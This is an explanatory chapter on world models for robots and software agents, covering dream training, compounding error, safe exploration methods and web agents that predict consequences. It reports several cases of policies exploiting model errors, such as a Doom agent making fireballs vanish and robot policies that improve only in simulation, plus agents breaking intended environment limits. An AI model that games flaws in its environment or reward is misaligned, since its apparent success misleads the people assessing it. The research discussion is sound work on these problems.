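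To make the copy, Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die, based on the agent's action and what had happened so far. They called the result a dream. The policy had only 1,088 weights, and an evolutionary algorithm improved it by trying variations and favouring the ones that survived longest in the dream.

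In early runs, the policy found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting. When a fireball began to form, the agent could sometimes make it vanish by moving in a particular way. Neither trick works in Doom itself. The policy also had the unusual advantage of receiving the prediction network's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compared to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

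### Dream scores and real scores

Like Dreamer's model, the prediction network draws each next step at random from several possible continuations, and a temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and then tested each in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
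| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two policies that scored highest in the dream did slightly worse in the real game than moving at random, which scores 210.

At a temperature of 0.1, the network almost always picks the likeliest continuation, and the monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does, so the policy never learns to dodge. Raising the temperature adds randomness, which brings the fireballs back and spoils tricks like the vanishing fireball that depend on the model reacting the same way each time. At 1.15, the dream was harder than Doom because the fireballs swerved unpredictably and the agent sometimes died for no reason. A policy that learned to handle this scored even higher in the real game than in the dream. At 1.30, the dream was too hard to learn much from, though the real scores varied less from game to game.

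Someone choosing by dream score alone would have picked the policy that actually performed worst of the five. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the right temperature only by testing the agents in the real game, where they often died.

### How errors grow and how training finds them

Predictions get worse the further ahead they go, because each one starts from the last. Suppose that at every step a world model adds 1 millimetre of error to the predicted position of the robot at the ledge and multiplies any existing error by a factor *k*. After *n* steps the error is (*k*<sup>n</sup> − 1)/(*k* − 1) millimetres, or *n* millimetres if *k* is 1.

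| Factor *k* | Error after 5 steps | After 15 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 mm | 8 mm | 10 mm |
| 1.0 | 5 mm | 15 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 6 mm | 32 mm | 1,164 mm |

A guide rail that nudges the robot back on course would keep *k* below 1. If a small deviation sends the robot further off course, *k* is above 1. The error is then tolerable after 15 steps, but after 50 the model might show the robot rolling down a ramp that the real robot would have missed by a metre.

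Models that predict video have the same problem. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared predicted and real video of a robot arm using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how closely two pictures match. The ratio fell from 23.6 decibels at frame 200 to 20.2 at frame 300, which means the average squared error per pixel roughly doubled. They left out tasks that needed more than 300 frames because the pictures became too blurred for training.

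Compounding error would occur even if the agent acted at random. Optimisation adds a separate problem, because it favours actions that the model overrates. Suppose the robot can choose among 100 routes, each really worth 4, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the robot picks a route at random, the model's prediction for it will be right on average. If it picks the route with the highest prediction, that prediction will average about 6.5, though the route is still worth 4. The average would be 5.5 with ten routes and 7.2 with a thousand, so comparing more routes makes the overestimate larger even though the model has no overall bias.

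Routes differ in real value, so a search in the model finds some that are truly better, along with some that only look better because of the model's errors. The danger is model exploitation, where most of the apparent gain comes from these errors. Over thousands of updates, training can lead the policy into situations that the recordings didn't cover, where the model's errors are largest. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes robot policies that seem to improve in the model while their success rate in the real world falls.

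Agents also exploit errors in hand-written environments. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including several in which agents broke what their designers had taken to be the limits of the environment. A programmer can fix a bug in a hand-written game, but in a generated world there is no line of code to correct, because nobody wrote the rule that makes a fireball vanish.

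Video models of robots also tend to predict success too often. Liu and colleagues found that Cosmos-Predict 2, a widely used model, often showed the gripper succeeding when it had narrowly missed. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both of the models it tested made tasks easier than they were. This is probably because people record robots mainly to produce examples for robots to imitate, so most recordings show success.

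Liu and colleagues therefore added near misses, in which a robot narrowly failed at its task, to the training data. Their model then predicted the right outcome in 90 to 92 per cent of test clips on three tasks, compared with 54 to 66 per cent without them.

### Keeping the policy honest

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short and start them from real situations, as Dreamer does with rollouts of 15 imagined steps. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to a robot that packs a phone in four stages. If each stage succeeds 70 per cent of the time, only 34 per cent of full-length rollouts reach the last stage, and by then the model has long been predicting from images it generated itself. *WoVR+* instead started equal numbers of rollouts from recorded images of the beginning of each stage, and rewarded the policy for finishing that stage. Together with the paper's other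 changes, this raised the real robot's success rate on the whole task from 30 to 75 per cent.

But a short rollout can't show consequences that appear after it ends. If the robot practises each stage separately, it won't be penalised for putting the phone down at an awkward angle in the first stage, even if that causes trouble in the fourth.

Designers can also estimate where the model is likely to be wrong by training an *ensemble*, several world models that start from different random weights and train on the same recordings. Their predictions should agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is sparse. Suppose three models predict a 1, 2 and 6 per cent risk of a cracked axle. Driving off the ledge is then worth 7.9, 6.8 or 2.4, an average of 5.7, which is more than the ramp's 4. Subtracting one standard deviation as a penalty for uncertainty leaves 3.3, so the robot takes the ramp.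 This is the right choice, since the true risk in the example is 30 per cent.

The penalty fails if all the models make the same mistake, which can easily happen when no recording shows a fall. Ha and Schmidhuber thought that uncertainty estimates helped somewhat but did not fully solve the problem.

Designers can also keep the policy close to what the recordings contain, as Dreamer 4 does by penalising departures from human play. Zhou and colleagues did this by changing how their robot explores. The policy issues several target positions at a time, and the usual method adds separate random noise to each, which makes the arm jitter in ways the model predicts badly. They instead shifted all the targets by the same random amount, so the arm tried new movements but made them smoothly. Any such restriction makes it harder to discover good actions that nobody recorded.

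The most direct remedy is to correct the model's errors in the situations the policy has reached. Dyna and Dreamer 3 do this throughout training, and Ha and Schmidhuber proposed it for tasks harder than their Doom level. Liu and colleagues tried it with a robot arm that had to put a cup on a plate and push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube because the model mispredicted the result of that movement. They ran the policy on the real arm, added the recordings to the model's training data, and trained again.

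In 30 real attempts at each task, the original policy succeeded 4 times with the cup and 8 times with the cube. After one round it succeeded 11 and 12 times, and after two rounds 15 and 16 times. The second round started again from the original policy, so longer practice can't explain the extra gain. It probably came from the better model, though with 30 attempts some of it could be chance. The policy still has to make its usual mistake on the real arm at least once before the model can learn to recognize it as a mistake.

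### Worlds made to order

The models described so far each cover one game or one robot's workspace. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in August 2025 as a limited research preview, generates a new world from a text prompt and lets a user or an agent move around in it. NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes it as running at 24 frames per second and staying consistent for minutes. Its predecessor was limited to 20 seconds and had no real-time interaction, according to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*.

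Generated worlds can be used to test an agent or to train one. DeepMind first used Genie 3 to test SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in video games, by giving SIMA goals to pursue in generated worlds. Genie 3 received SIMA's actions but not its goals, so it could not produce an outcome just because SIMA had been asked to achieve it.

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) introduced the next version of the agent that November, and DeepMind both tested and trained it in generated worlds. SIMA 2 had learned from human demonstrations and from practice in commercial games. When DeepMind tested it in new Genie 3 worlds, it oriented itself, understood instructions and took sensible steps towards its goals. Separately, DeepMind had the agent improve itself in Genie worlds. Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, set tasks and estimated how well the agent had done, and later versions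 of the agent trained on the stored experience. DeepMind's announcement gave no success rates for this training and did not say whether the skills carried over to other games.

A world model can be less accurate for testing a policy than for training one, because a policy under test isn't adapting to the model's errors and meets them only by chance. *PiL-World* (2026) uses a video model only to estimate how often robot policies would succeed, and reduced the error in those estimates from 63.2 to 12.0 per cent on three real tasks. An error of that size may be acceptable in a test, but a policy in training could learn to rely on the flaws that cause it. The same problem arises in testing if someone tries hundreds of policies in the model and keeps the one with the highest score.

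DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It adds sound, and Gemini models help keep its worlds coherent. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists the remaining limits: objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer sessions, interactions between several agents are hard to simulate, its versions of real places are not perfectly accurate, and a session lasts only a few minutes. The page describes training agents like SIMA in these worlds as a future application.

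Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, gives the example of someone who turns a corner in a generated castle and comes back to find an extra tower. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, distinguish between a video that flows smoothly and a world that stays the same underneath. The castle has smooth video but not a stable world. That might not bother a film-maker, but an agent in training can exploit it. If obstacles sometimes disappear when they are out of view, a policy may learn to look away from them.

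DeepMind has also begun trying Genie 4 with robots. In its example, a Gemini model writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. The resulting pictures could usefully show what the plan should look like, but they are weak evidence that it would work, because the captions specify what should happen next. The SIMA test did not provide that information.

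### From the video model to the real robot

The clearest evidence that training in a learned world can improve performance in the real one comes from robot arms. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that had learned from recorded demonstrations to turn a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements. They then had it practise in a video model for up to 40 steps at a time. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, judged from the generated video whether each attempt had succeeded, and training made the actions in successful attempts more probable.

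For comparison, they trained the same starting policy in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator that programmers had built to resemble this robot and its surroundings. The table gives success rates on the real arm, in per cent, from about 50 attempts per task:

| Task | Imitation only | Trained in SIMPLER | Trained in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 74 | 62 |
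| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4 | 32 | 72 |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8 | 40 | 78 |

The policy trained in the video model did much better on three tasks and worse on one. SIMPLER had one advantage, since its training included digital copies of the test scenes, while training in the video model did not include these four tasks. But the rewards also differed, because the policy so rarely finished a task in SIMPLER that Sharma and colleagues had to give it partial credit at each step. The gap may therefore not be due to the quality of the worlds alone.

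Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. Liu and colleagues used six tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, where imitation alone succeeded 82.9 per cent of the time on average. Training in their video model raised this to 95.7 per cent. Training in LIBERO's own simulator reached about 98.6 per cent, but that average covers a larger set of tasks. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) tested seven learned models on two simulated tasks and found that training in any of them beat imitation alone but fell short of training in the simulator.

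These results depend on where the policy is finally tested. In LIBERO, the policy is tested in the simulator itself, so the simulator makes no errors and a learned copy can at best equal it. For a real arm, the simulator is also an imperfect model, and a video model trained on real camera footage may be more accurate. In *WorldArena 2.0*, policies that had practised in two of the learned models completed 25 and 30 per cent of the stages of a bottle-lifting task on a real robot, compared with 10 per cent for imitation.

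The success rates are still too low for most practical work, and the tasks are short. Sharma and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit unrealistic physics in the video model, and recommend rigorous checks before anyone uses such a policy where safety matters.

### A practice ground or an inner environment

SIMA 2 trains in Genie much as a pilot learns from simulated crashes in a flight simulator, which is separate from the pilot's own imagination. DeepMind built the world and put the agent into it, and SIMA 2 does not run Genie to decide what to do next. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) draws a similar distinction between models coupled to a robot's policy and models that serve as outside simulators.

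Dennett's Popperian creature can test actions in its inner environment before choosing one. A robot policy trained in *World-Gymnast* no longer has access to the video model once it controls the real arm, so it acts without testing its options there first. Practice in many worlds might build some world model into the policy, as the theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests for a sufficiently capable agent, but that model would be different from the one that generated the practice.

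Whether an agent uses a model to choose its actions matters more than who built the model. A robot that compared several movements in a video model before making one would be running internal trials, even if engineers had installed the model. The Doom agent is an intermediate case. Its policy reads the prediction network's memory at every step, so the model is part of the agent even in the real game, but the agent never uses it to compare moves.

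In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave the video model the first image of the scene the real robot was about to face, and let the policy practise from there. The policy's success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62 to 100 per cent, though it generally became worse at other tasks. This was close to the robot using the video model as its own, but the researchers started the practice. A robot that started such practice itself whenever it met an unfamiliar drawer would make its mistakes with that drawer in the model before touching the real one.

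## Avoiding dangerous actions by imagining them first

A robot that practises with a drawer in a video model can't damage the real drawer. *Safe exploration* is harder because the agent keeps learning in the real environment. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) explains that every policy the agent uses along the way has to be safe, not only the final one. The agent also has to act early enough to prevent an accident, since a robot moving fast near a ledge may already be unable to brake in time.

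### A limit and a price

Researchers usually treat this as a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which events have costs as well as rewards. A collision might have a cost of 1, for example. The agent must find a policy *π* that

maximises *J*(*π*) while keeping *J*<sub>c</sub>(*π*) ≤ *d*.

Here *J*(*π*) is the policy's expected total reward, *J*<sub>c</sub>(*π*) is its expected total cost, and *d* is a limit the designers choose.

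The designers of the robot at the ledge could drop the penalty of 100 for breaking and instead limit cracked axles to an average of 0.05 per trip. If driving off has a 30 per cent chance of cracking an axle, it earns 10 × 0.7 − 1 = 6 and cracks 0.3 axles per trip on average. Taking the ramp earns 4 and cracks none.

Many methods turn the limit into a price for violations, called the *Lagrange multiplier* (*λ*). The policy maximises *J* − *λ*(*J*<sub>c</sub> − *d*), and after each round the program adjusts the price:

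new *λ* = max(0, *λ* + *μ* × (*J*<sub>c</sub> − *d*)).

Suppose the step size *μ* is 10 and the penalty weight starts at zero. Driving off exceeds the limit by 0.25, so the weight rises by 2.5 a round. When it reaches 7.5, driving off is worth 6 − 7.5 × 0.3 = 3.75, and the robot switches to the ramp. The ramp stays below the limit, so the weight falls by 0.5 a round. At 6.5, driving off is worth 4.05, and the robot goes back to it.

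The best policy within this limit drives off the ledge on one trip in six, which brings the average cost to exactly 0.05. A limit on expected cost can therefore still allow accidents. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) adds that the limit means little unless the cost reflects the physical hazard.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

The price can rise without a single cracked axle if the cost estimates come from a world model. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced an agent called LAMBDA that works in this way:

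1. It trains a Dreamer-type model, including a cost predictor, on its real experience.
2. It draws five versions of the model that are all plausible given that experience.
3. It runs the policy for 15 imagined steps in each version.
4. It keeps the highest of the five reward estimates and, separately, the highest of the five cost estimates.
5. It uses both to improve the policy, and then collects more real experience.

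Optimism about reward encourages the agent to try actions that might pay off, while pessimism about cost holds it back if any version predicts harm. Suppose five models put the chance of a cracked axle at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 per cent, and the robot must make the same choice on every trip:

| Estimate | Reward for driving off | Chance of a crack | Within the 5 per cent limit? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
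| Mean of the five models | 8.6 | 4 per cent | Yes | Drive off |
| Highest reward and highest cost | 8.9 | 10 per cent | No | Ramp |

The pessimistic estimate leads to the right choice, although it is far below the true risk of 30 per cent. If the fifth model's estimate had also been 4 per cent, the robot would have driven off under either rule.

The LAMBDA experiments used six tasks from Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots pursue goals among obstacles. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps. After training, LAMBDA was the only one of the four methods compared that met the limit on every task. Its record during training was worse:

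| Task | Cost per 1,000 steps during training | Cost per 1,000 steps after training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach a goal | 34 | 11.2 |
| Simple robot, reach a goal among more obstacles | 43 | 9.1 |
| Car, reach a goal | 36 | 23.1 |
| Simple robot, push a box | 17 | 21.4 |
| Simple robot, press buttons | 38 | 21.7 |
| Walking robot, reach a goal | 46 | 11.4 |

The robot spent about 34,000 of the million training steps on the first task in unsafe situations. LAMBDA's policy learned from imagined accidents generated by a model that had itself learned from real ones.

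During training, LAMBDA's average safety penalty per step was 47 per cent of an unconstrained agent's, compared with 40 and 41 per cent for two model-free methods that also used Lagrange multipliers, so the world model did not make each step safer. But LAMBDA learned most tasks in far fewer steps, which leaves less time for accidents. How to stay safe during learning remained an open question, which As and colleagues acknowledged.

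### Adding a cost predictor to Dreamer

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds to Dreamer 3 a predictor of safety violations and a critic that estimates future violations. One version trains its policy in imagination with a Lagrange multiplier, then acts without planning. Another plans every move much as PlaNet did, by repeatedly drawing action sequences that resemble the best ones so far, but it also predicts their safety violations. In each round it draws 500 sequences of 15 actions. If enough of them stay under the violation limit, the planner keeps those with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise, it keeps those with the fewest predicted violations. After six rounds, it draws a final sequence and performs its first action.

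On five tasks with camera images, the version trained in imagination earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, with a 94.3 per cent lower penalty for unsafe behaviour. In a racing game, it reduced the average number of steps with a skidding wheel from Dreamer 3's 580 to 0.04, while the reward fell only from 775 to 763. The planning version earned more reward in a task with moving obstacles, but had trouble finding the best way to push a box.

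These results depended on the model's quality. When Huang and colleagues stopped training it to reconstruct images, the cost did not fall. In the image tasks, they also had to set the planner's cost limit at 2, because model errors produced small positive cost estimates even when the agent was completely safe. A limit of zero could have ruled out every plan.

SafeDreamer's near-zero costs are those of the finished policy. Its first recordings come from a robot moving at random, and its cost predictor needs examples of collisions to learn what leads to them.

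### Staying within the limit while learning

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that starts with policies already known to be safe and gradually adds others. It considers only policies that would stay within the safety limit even in the worst plausible model, and first tries those whose results are hardest to predict. The new data reduce the model's uncertainty, so more policies qualify as safe. The agent starts pursuing reward only after this exploration phase.

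This works only if similar actions have similar enough results for the robot to learn about untried actions from safe ones. Suppose the robot is allowed at most 5 points of damage per drop, and its designers assume that each extra centimetre adds at most 1 point. If a 3-centimetre drop does no damage, the robot can safely try 8 centimetres. If that does 2 points of damage, it can try 11. But if the axle always snaps above 10 centimetres, the assumption is false and the 11-centimetre drop breaks the robot.

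When its assumptions hold, ActSafe keeps the expected safety penalty within the limit in every episode, with a probability that the designers choose in advance. In two simple simulated tasks, it used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches error bars to its predictions. It incurred no penalty during ten episodes of exploration, while a version that ignored the error bars incurred some.

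For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian processes with an ensemble of Dreamer-type models. Untrained neural networks give no useful warning of danger, so the researchers allowed a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which the agent was not penalised for unsafe behaviour. After that, it violated the safety limit much less than LAMBDA and SafeDreamer did. The warm-up was only 4 per cent of training, but on a real robot the worst accidents could happen during it.

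In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) avoided an unsafe warm-up by starting with a cautious policy, trained beforehand in a simulator or on recordings. Their agent, SOOPER, lets a new policy propose each action. It adds the penalty points for unsafe behaviour so far to a pessimistic estimate of the points that would follow if the robot took this action and the cautious policy then took over. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy acts instead. With a limit of 10, for instance, 6 points so far, 3 more predicted and 2 added for uncertainty would trigger the switch.

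Meanwhile, the new policy trains in the world model. An imagined rollout ends if the cautious policy would have taken over, and the final reward is a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid handing over control when it can safely do better.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the average safety penalty stayed within the limit throughout learning, and the final reward was about twice that of the cautious policy. This is some of the best evidence from a physical robot, because it covers the learning period. The car may still have hit tyres, since the penalty for a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy and was small for a gentle bump.

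The four methods make quite different assumptions:

| Method | Starting policy | Smoothness | Model error | Guarantee during learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | May be random | None stated | The true world is among the plausible models | None |
| SafeDreamer | Random | None stated | None stated | None |
| ActSafe | At least one policy known to be safe | Known limits on how sharply outcomes and costs can change | With high probability, the error bars always contain the truth | Expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability |
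| SOOPER | A cautious policy that is safe in every model plausible at the start | As for ActSafe | As for ActSafe | As for ActSafe |

The last two also assume normally distributed noise, although SOOPER stayed within its limits in simulations with a different kind of noise. A more serious concern is that the error bars may be wrong. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), which tested a related method on a ground robot, the remaining violations came mainly from badly chosen settings for the Gaussian process that predicted safety. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise warns that in methods based on constrained learning, approximation and sampling errors can push expected costs over the limit.

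There is still little evidence from real hardware. *SafeDojo* (2026) trained a robot policy on imagined trajectories, without risky real exploration. The policy achieved the best average results in the paper's physical tests, but these tests measured its performance after training. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduced falls during training, but only for a simulated robot.

### Dangers the model has never met

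A world model can predict a danger only if it has learned that the danger exists. LAMBDA's pessimism, like the uncertainty penalty for ensembles, does not help when every version of the model fails to predict the same danger.

Past accidents are the most direct source of knowledge about dangerous actions, and designers can arrange for them to do little damage. *WorldGuide* (2026) collects failures from a simulator with noisy controls and from half-trained policies. *FailureGen* (2026) combines the scene from a successful recording with the motion from a failed one to generate a video of a failure that never took place.

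In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on examples of failure helps a world model predict it. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by making the gripper let go too early, and ran the altered versions to see which ones failed. A model trained further on the standard recordings wrongly predicted success for 80 per cent of 484 failures it had not seen. For four models that also trained on the altered versions, the figure was between 30 and 43 per cent. In tests with a real robot arm moving a cup, the error rate fell from 90 to 33 per cent. But one of the four models also wrongly predicted failure for 38 per cent of successful attempts, up from 31 per cent.

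They also tested whether the lesson carried over to tasks for which the model had seen no altered versions. The table shows how often the model rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

| Set of tasks | Without altered versions | With altered versions from the first set |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 74 |
| Second | 52 | 63 |
| Third | 47 | 59 |
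| Fourth | 48 | 49 |

Knowledge of failure therefore generalised, but unevenly, and in the fourth set it hardly helped at all.

Demonstrations contain some information about danger even when they all succeed. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) found that a video model fine-tuned only on successes could still generate realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. These examples show that such a model can predict failure, but not that it does so reliably. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that even models that predicted overall success rates fairly accurately could be wrong about which failures occurred and when.

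Built-in knowledge can protect an agent before its first accident. The robot in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relied on hand-written geometric rules to stay safe while it learned. Such rules cover only the hazards their writers thought of, and a spill or a fragile object may be hard to describe geometrically.

*Latent safety filters* are meant for hazards of this kind. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a classifier learns to recognise failure in a world model's compressed states. The filter then uses imagined rollouts to find states from which the robot can't avoid failure, and overrides actions that would lead to them. But *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that the filter can't distinguish between situations that the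 model represents identically. If a full cup and an empty one have the same representation, the filter must allow the robot to tip both or neither.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model that, in situations outside its training data, wrongly predicted that a robot on the edge of failure would jump to a safe state. The safety filter relied on these predictions, so it missed even kinds of failure it had learned about. The paper's remedy is to treat states as unsafe when an ensemble's predictions disagree too much. This would keep the robot away from unfamiliar hazards such as a ledge, but also from unfamiliar things that are safe, such as a ramp.

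*When World Models Lie* (2026) instead compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, and makes the filter more cautious as the errors grow. This could protect a robot whose wheels gradually lose their grip, because small errors would come before a large one. It would not help at a ledge if the first error appeared only when the robot fell.

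## Language-model agents that predict consequences before acting

A robot's world model usually has to learn about a hazard from experience or recordings. A language model can also learn from text, and people have written a great deal about what happens when someone deletes a file or presses "Buy now". It can often predict the result of an action it has never taken, so programmers can build an agent in which a single language model suggests actions, predicts their results and rates the predicted results.

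Reasoning via Planning, an early example published by Shibo Hao and colleagues in 2023, used a language model as the world model for a search over imagined steps. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to agents that operate websites, with a program called WebDreamer. Many actions on websites, such as submitting an order, are hard or impossible to undo.

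### Two buttons on a shopping site

Suppose someone asks an agent to order a desk lamp for delivery to their office. The lamp's page has two buttons, "Buy now" and "Add to basket". "Buy now" places an order at once, which the shop will not cancel, and sends it to the customer's saved home address. WebDreamer would go through these steps:

1. Propose: the language model suggests several actions and drops the irrelevant ones.
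2. Predict: it describes briefly what each remaining action would change on the page.
3. Score: it rates each predicted result as 1 (task complete), 0.5 (on track) or 0 (wrong). The program averages the ratings over several predictions.
4. Act: the program performs the action with the highest average, looks at the real page that follows, and starts again.

The ratings might come out like this:

| Button | Typical prediction | Ratings | Average |
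|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | The shop sends the lamp to the home address | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 |
| Add to basket | The basket opens, with a choice of address | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent adds the lamp to the basket. The process meets all four conditions for an internal trial, and dependence is easy to establish because ordinary code picks the action with the highest average. If most of the predictions had wrongly shown the lamp going to the office, the agent would have chosen "Buy now" and sent the lamp to the wrong address.

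The scoring rule also does not account for whether an action can be undone. A button with an even chance of finishing the task or ruining it scores 0.5 on average, the same as a safe step that is certain to be on track. If the button's chance of success rose to 60 per cent, the agent would choose it over the safe step. A designer who wanted a more cautious agent would have to add a penalty for irreversible mistakes.

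### Reacting, searching and predicting

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that simply reacts to each page and with one that searches by actually clicking through the site. To back out of a dead end, the searching agent resets the site and repeats its earlier clicks. This works on VisualWebArena, a set of test websites that researchers host themselves, but nobody can reset a real shop after placing an order. The other two benchmarks use real websites, so the searching agent has no score there. The table gives success rates in per cent:

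| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts directly | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Searches by clicking | 26.2 | – | – |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as world model | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, small untrained world model | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer, the same small model after training | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

With GPT-4o, WebDreamer completed 14 more tasks than the reacting agent out of 233, 11 more out of 100 and 5 more out of 104. Chance could account for some of any one of these gains, but WebDreamer did better in all three comparisons. It was also much faster than the agent that searched by taking real actions. On a site of classified advertisements, WebDreamer took 184 seconds per task, the searching agent 749 and the reacting agent 68.

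Gu and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the predictions or just from evaluating the candidate actions a second time. They removed the predictions and had the model rate the actions themselves. On the shopping tasks, this version did only a little better than the reacting agent and much worse than the full WebDreamer.

WebDreamer did best when it predicted one step ahead, and its advantage shrank when it predicted two or three. In longer rollouts, the model tended to propose convenient actions that the predicted page did not offer, so every course of action began to look promising.

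### World models trained on screens

Later projects trained world models specifically for computer use. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trained one on more than a million recorded sessions on the open web. The model takes a text outline of a page and an action, and predicts the outline of the next page.

When GPT-4o acted directly on MiniWob++, a benchmark of small web tasks, it succeeded 64.3 per cent of the time. When WebWorld first predicted the results of three candidate actions, the success rate rose to 65.5 per cent with GPT-4o judging the predictions and 67.5 per cent with GPT-5 judging them. The standard error was about 1.9 points, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

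Training on simulated sessions helped more. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 sessions generated with WebWorld. Its success rate rose from 49.4 to 59.3 per cent on MiniWoB++ and from 9.8 to 20.7 per cent on WebArena, a harder benchmark. The small model had more room to improve than GPT-4o, so the two gains are not directly comparable. But *DynaWeb* (2026) also found that an agent trained partly in a web world model beat one that used such a model to look ahead.

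Some actions in desktop programs are also irreversible, because "undo" does not reverse everything. *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model trained on Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The model first describes in words what an action would change, then generates a picture of the next screen. In one case, an agent had to add a password to a spreadsheet. The model predicted the result of clicking each of three items, and the agent chose "Protect Workbook".

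Predicted pictures raised GPT-4o's task score from 45.6 to 47.2 per cent over the whole test, and the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 39.0 to 41.9 per cent. Two of the four agents did worse when given both the predicted picture and the predicted description than with no prediction. Guan and colleagues suggest that the two predictions sometimes conflicted, or that their errors added up.

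Generating a whole screen is also wasteful if only one menu has changed. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) proposes predicting only what the action changes, in compressed form. The reasoning is similar to the argument for models that leave out irrelevant detail.

A system can also use a prediction to veto an action. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes between using a world model to choose among possible futures and using it to check an action the agent has already proposed. *SeerGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks actions by predicting what a tap on a phone would do, so that it can intervene before an unsafe tap.

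### Predicting what code does, and running it

Computer code is a good test of prediction because a program's behaviour is exactly defined. *CWM* (2025) introduced Meta's Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model trained on records of running programs. Its data include more than 120 million Python functions, with the values of the variables after each line. Suppose a function starts with *y* = 1 and then adds *y* × *i* to *y* for *i* = 0, 1 and 2. The model learns to predict that *y* will be 1, then 2, then 6, without running the function.

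With this training, smaller test versions of the model predicted what a function returns with 73.9 per cent accuracy, up from 44.6. Their success at fixing real software bugs hardly changed, at 18.4 per cent compared with 18.6, so knowing what each line does is evidently only a small part of repairing a large program. Adding recordings of agents working on software raised the success rate to 22.1 per cent.

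An agent can also run the code in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do no harm outside. This tests the code outside the model, so the result can't contain the model's errors, although the sandbox may differ from the system where the code will eventually run. The full Code World Model fixed 53.9 per cent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with one attempt each. Submitting the most common of several attempts raised this to 58.4 per cent. Running the attempts against existing tests and new ones written by the model raised it to 65.8 per cent.

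Imagined and real trials work well together. In one example from *CWM*, the model wrote a program, predicted its output for several inputs, then ran it and compared the results with its predictions. A mismatch would have meant a mistake in either the program or the prediction.

### How accurate the predictions are

An agent needs to foresee what its actions will change, and early tests of language models on this task were discouraging. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) tested how well models such as GPT-4 predict the next state of simple text games. When an action changed something non-trivial, the best accuracy was 59.9 per cent. If errors are independent, the chance of getting ten such steps right is 0.599<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. *RLVR-World* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on the same kind of prediction. The trained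 model's accuracy was 73.6 per cent when the action changed nothing, but only 33.1 per cent when it changed something.

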